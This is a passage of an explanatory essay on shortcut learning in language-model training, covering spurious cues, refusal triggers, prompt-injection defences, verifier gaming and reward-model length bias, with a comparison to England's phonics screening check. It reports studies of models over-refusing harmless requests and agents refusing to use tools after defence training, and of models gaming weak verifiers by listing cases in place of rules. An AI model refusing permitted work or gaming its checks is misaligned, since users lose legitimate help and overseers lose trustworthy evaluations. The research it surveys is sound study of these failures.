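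The effect of rank depended on how prominent the dates were. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured reliance on dates as the difference in accuracy between test texts with helpful dates and texts with none. When half of the texts in the chosen class contained a single date, higher-rank models relied on it more. When dates made up a tenth of the words, higher-rank models relied on them less. For the smallest model, the difference fell from 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. They suggest that a low rank limits overfitting when the false signal is weak, while a higher rank lets the model also learn real features when the signal is strong.

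They also conclude that longer training doesn't help, but their figures contradict this. At rank 1, the difference shrank from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. Some of that decrease may reflect better accuracy on texts without dates, which leaves less room for a date to help. But the remaining difference shows that the models never completely stopped using the dates.

Models can also use the topic of a text as a cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of reviews, using a set in which every review that mentioned ambiance was favourable. The model lost accuracy on a test in which this link was reversed. The training prompts included tags naming the topics, which the paper notes made the cue easier to learn. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues' image experiments, the tags increased the cue's availability without changing its reliability.

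Imitating examples is only one way to fine-tune a model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Both can pick up any feature that good answers share. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared the two methods with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on nine datasets. They planted an irrelevant regularity in either 10% or 90% of the examples, then tested the models on ordinary questions. The table shows accuracy at the two levels for five of the datasets, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights:

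| Regularity in the correct answers | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: includes "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: includes a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: found late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
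| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in mathematics and that SFT is better for questions about documents. The table gives this only limited support. DPO's lead over SFT in mathematics and SFT's lead on most of the document tasks already appear when only 10% of the examples are affected, so they probably have more to do with the methods than with the planted regularities. The change in scores from 10% to 90% is more informative, and it is small in most rows. On the document tasks, the large falls were mainly in models trained with SFT.

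A small change does not prove that a model ignored the regularity. A model that had learned to put "the" in every solution would score no worse on an ordinary mathematics test, since most solutions contain the word anyway, but a model that repeats "No answer" gets nearly every ordinary question wrong. The test therefore measures how much harm a regularity does, not how thoroughly the model learned it. In two further tasks that required following constraints on wording, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so the results provide almost no evidence about the planted features.

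### Safety training

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on examples of such requests paired with refusals. Much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The phrases "create a video" and "Can you help me" accompany the refusal as reliably as the dishonest purpose does. The researchers call such phrases refusal triggers.

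To test whether models learn to refuse requests because of their wording, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful training requests into harmless ones while keeping as much of the wording as possible. A version of Llama 3 modified to rarely refuse anything refused 4% of these rewritten requests. After supervised fine-tuning on the harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. When the training mix also included general harmless instructions, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of harmless versions worded less like the originals. The lower rate for the less similar versions suggests that similarity to the harmful examples caused many of the refusals.

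The choice of harmless examples strongly affected how often the model refused harmless questions. With about 22,000 general examples in the mix, the same model refused 96% of the questions in a school mathematics test, although it had refused none before. When the researchers replaced these with 248 harmless examples that reused the wording of the harmful ones, the model refused only 1%. For a modified Qwen model, the same change reduced refusals from 30% to zero. The matched examples work like the plain pages in the picture book, because they separate the cue from the answer that usually goes with it. With these examples, however, both models also refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. Stock phrases in the training answers may also contribute to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) proposes that when many answers open with the same refusal, the model comes to associate that opening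 with superficial features of the prompts.

Other safety training aims to protect models against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defended models on prompts containing two unrelated, harmless exam questions. On a test of general knowledge, one defended version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. The original model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. In many defence datasets, the attack comes late in the prompt, so position is a reliable cue during training.

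Li and colleagues found similar effects for vocabulary and topic. Adding one word that was common in the attack examples raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while adding other technical words did not. Accuracy on subjects missing from the defence data fell by up to 40%. The comparison between words is the most convincing part because only the inserted word differed.

The same kind of training can interfere with ordinary work. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks to *agents*, models that carry out a job in several steps using tools such as email or file storage. Agents built on the original models failed at the first step on about 3% of the tasks. With either of two common defences, they failed at that step on 47% to 77%. Under one defence, they mostly produced commands that the software could not interpret, and under the other they refused to use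 the tools. The agents had not yet read any outside text, so suspicious content cannot have caused these failures.

First-step failures overstate the damage in some cases. One defended Llama agent got its first step right on only 23% of the tasks but still finished 80% within the ten-step limit, compared with 87% for the original. A defended Mistral agent did worst, finishing 1% of the tasks, down from 51%. A newer defence from Meta did almost no harm, with its agent failing at the first step on 5% of the tasks and finishing 86%, so defence training need not do this much damage.

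Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcut learning. That explanation fits the refusals fairly well, but it fits the malformed commands less well, since a model can get worse at writing correct commands if its fine-tuning contains few of them, even if it hasn't learned any false cue for an attack.

### What size and instruction tuning changed

In the experiments by Shaib and colleagues, larger OLMo-2 models were more accurate on paraphrased in-domain prompts, scoring 0.53 with 1 billion weights, 0.75 with 7 billion and 0.84 with 13 billion. But when prompts kept the exact wording, accuracy fell by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 respectively from in-domain to cross-domain, with no sign of improvement as size increased. Models that had only been pretrained learned the link between grammar and subject, and so did versions that had also had *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on a wide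 range of requests and good answers.

Size did not reliably protect models from stray dates either. When dates made up a tenth of the words, they raised the accuracy of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights by 12.3 points, but that of a Llama model with 8 billion by only about 1 point. Llama may still have relied heavily on the dates, because it already got 96% of reviews right and could gain at most four points. To measure reliance properly, the researchers would have to put the dates on reviews of the wrong class.

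In the experiment where most of the correct answers were "no answer", SFT harmed the largest model most. At the 90% level, the Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 7.0%, while the models with 8 and 3 billion scored 13.3% and 12.2%. With DPO, the largest model scored 33.3%, close to its 34.8% at the 10% level. The training method affected scores much more than model size did here.

Murray and colleagues found misplaced habits in every commercial model they examined, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." An automated search produced 75 prompts for each habit. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 9% of the relevant prompts, compared with 52% for Haiku, and refused a harmless request on 1%, compared with 100%. But Opus wrote unnecessary code about as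 often as Haiku, and was more likely to focus on a technical task when the user was in distress. The search was designed to find failures, so these percentages are far higher than the rates in ordinary use. The training data for these models are not public, so nobody outside the companies can trace the habits to their source.

Modern models may still answer the old inference questions from incomplete evidence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation* (2026) tested this by deleting all the nouns from the questions, which should make many of them impossible to answer. On a large standard set, GPT-4o kept 56% of its advantage over chance and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%, while RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the task, kept 72%. On another set, GPT-4o kept 48%, RoBERTa 19% and Mistral 17%. The models could have used leftover cues, remembered the original questions, or worked out the relation from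 the verbs and other remaining words. These explanations cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

Shaib and colleagues did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering, as many current models do. Lin and colleagues have some evidence on such models from Sokoban. They kept the instruction fixed but trained on example answers that included worked reasoning, written by a model that had already learned the game through reinforcement learning. Qwen then solved 73% of the puzzles when the moves were named with letters, 80% with numbers and 22% with mixed symbols. It had solved none after training on bare answers. Llama solved 32%, 43% and 21%. After training with both worked reasoning and random action names, each model solved at least 95% of the puzzles under all three sets of new names. On larger boards with two boxes, Qwen still solved only 40% and Llama 30%.

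## Does rewarding correct answers avoid the problem?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model imitates example answers and can copy their accidental features. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives it no example answers to imitate, so there may be less room for shortcuts. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on two tasks, and its title became a slogan for the idea.

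They used a Llama model with 11 billion weights that can process both text and images. After some initial SFT, they trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each. One task was a version of the make-24 card game described earlier, in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed street directions. It had to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and with relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows the share of card games won and of correct navigation steps under the changed rules:

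| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, though only slightly in the card game. Supervised fine-tuning lowered every score, most of all in navigation. It had a similar effect in the Sokoban experiments with a fixed instruction.

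Chu and colleagues attribute this result to the outcome-based reward and to the model's chance to revise its answers after feedback from the verifier. Training raised the model's success under the unfamiliar rule by only 0.48 points when it had one attempt at each card problem, but by 5.99 points when it had ten.

Rewarding the outcome can't be the whole explanation. The stated rule never changed in training, so a model that ignored the rule received the same reward as one that read it. *RL's Razor* (2025) offers another explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it already produces, so training tends to change it less than imitating someone else's answers would. The paper found that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities move on the new task, regardless of the training method.

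If that is right, the Llama model could already follow a stated rule to some extent, and reinforcement learning preserved this ability while SFT erased it. Consistent with this, when Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already had too much SFT, the model kept using the training rule and did not recover.

### Was the comparison fair?

SFT can produce broad improvements under other conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights had improved at mathematics but little in other subjects. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a graduate-level science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test. Scores on several tests fell early in training before rising above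 their starting level, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

The quality of the solutions mattered too. A set with poorer solutions lowered the same model's programming score to 20.4%. Weaker models gained little even from the good solutions and tended to write very long answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that these models copied the length of the reasoning without learning the method, which would also be a shortcut.

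In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at how much data reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each receive. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks in areas such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the general tasks.

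However, reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem, including wrong ones, so Hou and colleagues built larger SFT datasets. SFT on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, came close to reinforcement learning on the general tasks. SFT matched it when they added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, bringing the total to about 138,000. The wrong answers may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound.

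SFT's results also depended on where the answers came from. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the 138,000 answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. This is good evidence that imitation can pass on a general skill, but it doesn't show that developers could skip reinforcement learning, because the model that generated most of the examples had been trained with it.

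The general reasoning scores may also depend partly on the format of the answers. One of the twelve tasks is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, on which guessing would score about 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the model trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and a model that imitated one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1%. A score so far below chance probably means the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the form it expected. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

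Many developers use SFT and then reinforcement learning, but researchers still disagree about how best to combine them. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that traced some reported advantages of other methods to bugs in training software. After the researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results.

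### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more examples of rare ways to solve a problem. Most solutions to a set of algebra problems might involve rearranging an equation, while a few involve testing small cases or working backwards from the result. A model that has seen only the common method will struggle with a science question that needs one of the others. If a method appears in one in 500 answers, a set of 15,000 answers has about 30 examples of it and a set of 138,000 has about 276.

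To test this, the researchers had another language model label the methods in each answer, which gave 138 methods. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. The evidence is suggestive, but larger datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test whether removing the rare methods from a large dataset eliminated the benefit.

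They also analysed a very small network mathematically. Each question has *K* correct answers, each matched to a different clue in the question. The SFT examples mostly use the same answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the total probability of all the correct answers, and the network ends up giving each one a probability of about 1/*K*. The researchers then tested the network on questions that contain only one of the clues.

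The network trained by reinforcement learning answers these questions almost perfectly. After SFT, accuracy depends on the share of examples that used the answer the remaining clue calls for. It is nearly perfect if that share was at least 1/log *K*, but at most 50% if it was 1/*K* or less. With *K* = 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Drawing more answers from the same model mainly adds examples and leaves each method's share about the same. Because the theorem concerns that share, it explains the importance of rare methods better than the benefit of a larger dataset.

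### A rule and a list of trains

The comparisons so far assumed that the verifier could tell a good answer from a bad one. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a verifier that couldn't. Their tasks ask a model to infer a rule from examples, and a simple one has these facts:

- train0 has a red car and goes east.
- train1 has a blue car and goes west.

The model has to write a general rule that picks out the eastbound trains. A good answer is "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The model could also write "train0 is eastbound", which repeats one of the given facts and explains nothing.

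The verifier applies the model's answer to the given trains and checks whether it marks every eastbound train and no westbound one. The rule marks train0 because its car is red, and the list marks train0 because train0 is on it. Both leave out train1, so both earn the reward. The verifier doesn't compare the answer with a reference rule because the same rule can be written in many ways.

To separate the two answers, Helff and colleagues rename train0 to t1, train1 to t2, and the cars in the same way, but keep the colours and directions. They then apply the original answer to the renamed trains. The rule marks t1, which still has a red car, but the list marks nothing because no train is called train0 any more. The researchers call this *isomorphic verification* because the two versions have the same logical structure. It needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models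 whose reasoning traces are hidden.

In this task, the train's name is a perfectly reliable cue until the renaming makes it useless. Some answers relied on names less openly. GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, but it identified each car by name, so the rule also fails after renaming.

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 of these tasks, at 20 levels of difficulty, to a range of models. In total, the models used 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The researchers suggest that models fall back on lists when finding the rule becomes too difficult. GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced about three-quarters of the shortcuts. It used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and found a valid rule on only 3% of them. The full GPT-5 used a shortcut on one of these 250 tasks and found a valid rule on 50%.

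For GPT-5 mini, the researchers also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Valid rules, levels 11–15 | Valid rules, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 8% | 0 |
| Medium | 50% | 23% | 32 |
| High | 74% | 44% | 84 |

(The paper's counts for each difficulty level add up to 83 at high effort.) More effort produced more shortcuts but also many more valid rules, so the extra computing did not all go into gaming the verifier, although some of it may have helped the model find lists that would pass.

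None of the models without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as GPT-4o, used a shortcut. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI does not publish its training methods and the paper had to assume which OpenAI models had RLVR. Two versions of the open model Olmo 3 were trained with RLVR and also used no shortcuts, but Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training, used 13.

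A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights on these tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original verifier and the other using the version with renamed trains. Throughout both runs, they scored the answers with both verifiers, on a scale up to 10.

With the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Since the two runs differed only in the verifier, this is fairly direct evidence that the model learned to list trains because the weak check rewarded it, and that renaming removed that reward.

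The experiment used one model size and one benchmark, with one run per verifier, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning. Renaming also catches only answers that depend on names. A model could list each eastbound train's colour, length and load, and this list would pass both checks. Testing the answer on new trains could reveal that it is only a list.

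### Programs that pass weak tests

Programming tasks can have the same weakness. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and all three tests use positive numbers. A program that starts at zero and keeps any larger number it finds will pass, even though it returns zero for a list of negative numbers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured what happens when a model trains on tests like these.

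The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests for each exercise. Zhang trained copies of a Qwen programming model with 1.5 billion weights on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests to set the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the study by publicly fixing the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data.

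The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Zhang used the extra tests to score both groups on exercises that neither had trained on, and the models trained with the original tests did only 0.20 points worse. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Two other models with 1 to 1.3 billion weights also stayed within the margin.

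Training raised the Qwen model's score on new MBPP exercises by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, which left little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of that gain. The average could also hide harm on particular exercises. On new exercises whose original tests were weak, the Qwen models trained with the weak tests scored 1.6 points lower, but another model differed in the opposite direction.

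Programs that failed an extra test weren't always wrong, because some of the extra tests were faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded programs that had earned a reward from the weak original tests but failed the extra ones, and judged about 48% of them to be wrong.

Training did not seem to make these errors more common. Programs that passed only the weak tests made up a steady share of the rewarded programs in two of the three models and a falling share in the third. Zhang also identified 11 cases in which a characteristic wrong output kept earning rewards. Zhang then sampled programs from the models as they were before training and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. In nine of the 11 cases, the wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training.

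The training algorithm helps explain this. It draws a group of answers to the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that three of eight programs are correct, two are wrong but pass the weak tests, and three fail. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and all five passing programs exceed it by 0.375, so the algorithm makes all five more likely without favouring the wrong ones. It favours wrong programs over correct ones only when every passing program is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the Qwen model's groups that had at least one passing program.

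In a later experiment, Zhang trained the other two models for 800 steps and found no increase in the rewarded errors. The evidence was strong for only one model, because Zhang ran the other too few times to detect a modest increase. These results don't show what a larger model would do, or whether a much longer run would change the outcome.

### Which errors can a model learn to exploit?

The two studies agree that a weak verifier can make training look more successful than it was, but they disagree about whether the model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, including these two, and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it.

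Listing the eastbound trains works on every train task, so a model that discovers the method on one task can use it on all the others. In the Python exercises, by contrast, a program that mishandles negative numbers passes only where the tests leave out negative numbers, and the next exercise has a different gap. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one wrong solution even for that exercise.

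Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for this explanation in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* because they introduced the verifier's errors themselves. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier made moderate numbers of random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy. The result was very different when the verifier accepted every answer containing a particular word.

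If the word was "Certainly", the model added it to the start of otherwise normal working, and its accuracy stopped improving early. If the word was "python", the model began to write imitation Python code and made up the output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no errors.

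Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the model's answers used the rewarded pattern at the start and whether those answers were better or worse than its others. Common patterns that went with worse answers led to collapse, while those that went with better answers led to a plateau. Rare patterns that went with worse answers usually disappeared.

The verifier's overall error rate did not reliably predict how well training went. In one version, the verifier accepted any result close enough to the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the correct result. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, probably because the model was pushed to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

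They also replaced the faulty verifier with a correct one at every tenth step. This largely repaired the runs that had levelled off, much as occasional plain pages taught the letters in the picture-book example. But the models usually kept the pattern that the faulty verifier had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In runs where accuracy had collapsed, using the correct verifier at every tenth step was not enough, but using it at every second step was.

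Differences in model size and ability may also help explain why the train study and the Python study had different results. Helff and colleagues trained a model about five times as large, and it had already learned to reason at length. The Python exercises may also have been easier to solve without a shortcut. Training small and large models on both kinds of task could show how much each difference matters.

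### Reward models that favour length and format

No program can check whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear. Developers often use a *reward model* for such tasks, which is a network that gives each answer a score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the better one. If the better answer scores *a* and the other scores *b*, the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the better one is

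1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, it gives that preference a probability of 88%. Training increases this probability across all the pairs. If people usually preferred the longer or more neatly formatted answer, the reward model can increase the probability by giving points for length or formatting. It can therefore learn a shortcut before it is used to train the language model.

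In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a standard collection of such pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. The more elaborate presentation belongs to the correct answer in the easy pairs and to the wrong answer in the hard ones. A reward model with 4 billion weights chose correctly in 91.3% of the easy pairs and 41.3% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so presentation often outweighed correctness. A model with 8 billion weights scored 90.3% on the easy pairs and 49.8% on the hard ones.

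Liu and colleagues then rewrote the preferred answers to remove surface features such as formatting and stock phrases, and measured how much the reward model's preference changed. In the next training step, they gave less weight to pairs with a large change. This raised the scores on hard pairs, where presentation favoured the wrong answer, to 54.4% for the larger model and 50.0% for the smaller one, which is still no better than chance. Scores on easy pairs barely changed.

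A language model trained on such scores can learn to write longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer on one test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words and word fragments). When the researchers changed how the reward treated length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens, while the model's quality score on that test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So the model did not need most of the extra length to improve in quality.

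Some developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training still works when an inexpensive judge makes mistakes. But in its runs on legal and financial questions, average answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The paper notes that these figures don't show whether the extra text was useful. With one judge for medical questions, a small model's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

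Length doesn't account for all the improvement from reward models, though. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared several trained models on open-ended questions and adjusted the results for length and formatting. The adjustment lowered the win rates of the models with longer answers by 2.4 to 2.9 points but left the ranking unchanged.

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained on data selected to discourage long answers scored short wrong answers above correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several related features at once, so correcting for one can lead a language model to exploit another. It cites work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

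## How can a test tell the skill from the shortcut?

A matched test can't tell the skill from the shortcut, because its items have the same regularities as the training material. In the film-review example, a rule based only on the final punctuation mark scored 95% on new reviews. Developers usually hold back part of their data for this kind of test. The machine-learning group bit-ml, which built a tool for finding shortcuts, warns that if both parts of the data contain the same shortcut, the scores can look excellent until the model goes into use.

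A better test breaks the link between the cue and the answer. Suppose that a favourable review reads "A triumph from start to finish!" A tester could edit it in four ways:

| Edit | New version | Right answer | Answer from punctuation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | A triumph from start to finish | Favourable | A guess |
| Set the cue against the skill | A triumph from start to finish. | Favourable | Unfavourable |
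| Change what should not matter | A triumph from beginning to end! | Favourable | Favourable |
| Change what should matter | A disaster from start to finish! | Unfavourable | Favourable |

Removing the cue shows whether the learner can manage without it, but not whether they will still rely on it when it is present. A child who reads "sand" correctly on a plain page might still say "beach" if there is a picture of one. A low score is also ambiguous, because the learner may be confused by an item that looks odd.

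A test can make the learner choose between the cue and the skill by using items where the two lead to different answers, but the tester has to know the cue to write such items. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed in simulations that even a perfect score doesn't prove that the shortcut has gone.

Rewording the review would expose a learner that relied on the phrase "start to finish", but not one that relied on punctuation or gave the same answer to everything. Changing "triumph" to "disaster" would expose the other two, but edits that reverse the meaning can add new cues. In the early inference datasets, for example, the word "not" made many of the contradictions easy to identify.

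### Nonsense words

To read a nonsense word such as "pib", a child has to sound out the letters, because she can't have memorised the word and can't guess it from a story or from meaning.

England has used invented words since 2012 in its phonics screening check, which state schools give to pupils aged about six. Each child reads 40 words aloud to a teacher, 20 real and 20 invented. The *Assessment framework for the development of the year 1 phonics screening check* (2012) explains that each invented word appears with a picture of an imaginary creature, and the child has to say what kind of creature it is. From the picture, she can tell not to look for a word she knows. Unlike the picture in a predictable book, it doesn't let her guess the word, because nobody has told her what the creature is called.

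The framework also rules out invented words that sound like real ones, such as "beek". Between 40% and 60% of the real words must be uncommon, so that most children have to decode them. But decoding alone isn't always enough, because some spellings have several pronunciations and a child needs to know the spoken word to choose between them (*Decoding the phonics screening check*, 2017). For example, a child who doesn't know the word "blow" might rhyme it with "cow".

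Castles, Polito and colleagues (2018) examined the errors of 64 children in Year 2, the year after the check, in *Do nonword reading tests for children measure what we want them to?* The better readers were less likely to misread a nonsense word as a real one, although some critics expected such words to penalise good readers, who might turn "flarm" into "farm". The better readers' most common error was to say another invented word very similar to the right one.

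Duff, Mengoni and colleagues (2015), in *Validity and sensitivity of the phonics screening check*, compared the check with other tests taken by 160 children in York. Its correlation with measures of reading accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic were only about 0.45, so the check was not just measuring general ability. Of the 16 children whose scores on standard reading tests put them at risk of reading difficulties, 14 failed the check.

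A later correction, *On the validity and sensitivity of the phonics screening check*, added that only 31% of the children who failed the check were at risk according to a standardised reading test. That share is low mostly because of where the government set the pass mark. In the original data, 45 children failed and only 16 were at risk, so even if the check had failed all 16, they would have made up only 36% of the failures. Teachers' assessments of phonics also identified children at risk, and Duff and colleagues concluded that the money might be better spent on helping teachers monitor their pupils.

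### Has the phonics check improved reading?

In 2012, 58% of Year 1 children met the expected standard in the phonics screening check. According to the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment*, the figure reached 82% in 2018, fell to 75% after the pandemic and was back at 82% in 2026.

Some of the children who passed the check in its first years probably should not have. Teachers mark the check themselves, and in 2012 and 2013 they knew the pass mark was 32. *Phonics screening Check Evaluation* (Walker, Sainsbury and colleagues, 2015) reports a dip in the number of children just below that mark and a spike at it. If the distribution had been smooth, about 46% of children would have passed in 2012 instead of 58%. Since 2014 the government has withheld the pass mark until after the check. Schools Week reported that a smaller spike remained after this change.

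Coaching is another concern. Schools told Walker and colleagues that they now spent more time on nonsense words. A child who practises on a wide range of invented words is practising decoding, but lessons that covered only the spellings that tend to come up would be a problem. In the first three years, 15 of the 85 letter-sound patterns that the check could have tested accounted for 67% of the times a pattern was tested, and 27 never appeared. A school that noticed this could raise its results by teaching the frequent patterns at the expense of the others, though the figures don't show that any school did.

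Targets can distort teaching as well. The government wants 90% of children to pass in Year 1. FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, warns that a target based on a pass mark draws attention to children just below it. In 2024 the next 10% of children below the pass mark had marks from 14 to 31, so many were a long way from passing. A target for the average mark would give schools credit for improving any child's score.

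The gains in phonics have not led to a clear improvement in reading. Walker and colleagues found that results in reading and writing at age seven rose at a similar pace before and after the check began. Campbell and Kelly (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Reading the data*, written for the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation. After adjustment for differences between pupils and schools, the share of seven-year-olds reaching the expected standard in reading rose from 85% to 88% over the last three year groups before the check, and from 90% to 91% over the first three after it. England's score in an international reading test in 2021 did not differ significantly from its scores in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

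This is weak evidence that the check had no effect. Every school started using it in the same year, so there is no comparison group, and schools were already teaching more phonics. About 90% of seven-year-olds were reaching the standard, which left little room for improvement. The national tests for eleven-year-olds changed in 2016, a year before the first children to take the check sat them. In *EPI calls for review of phonics screening check*, Whittaker reports criticism of how the institute interpreted changes in national test results.

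The results also fit the idea that decoding is only part of reading. The government deliberately left comprehension out of the check, so children who decode as well as their classmates but understand less of what they read will still pass. That is reasonable for a test of decoding, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that a child can read.

### Minimal edits and renumbered problems

Tests of language models have used the same kinds of edit. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues introduced *contrast sets*, in which experts make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. For example, an expert might replace "triumph" with "disaster" in a film review. On some of the ten datasets they edited, models scored up to 25% lower than on the original items. Since the rest of each item stayed the same, the models had evidently been relying on features the experts had not changed.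 But experts must write each edit by hand, and they tend to change the features they already consider important.

For mathematics, a program can produce the variations. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at £3 each and 5 buns at £2 each, and the problem asks how much money she takes. The answer is £46. If the numbers change to 14 loaves and 6 buns, the answer becomes £54, so a model that has memorised "46" will fail, but one that has memorised the steps for this type of problem will still pass. Models generally scored lower when the numbers changed, but some of the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder.

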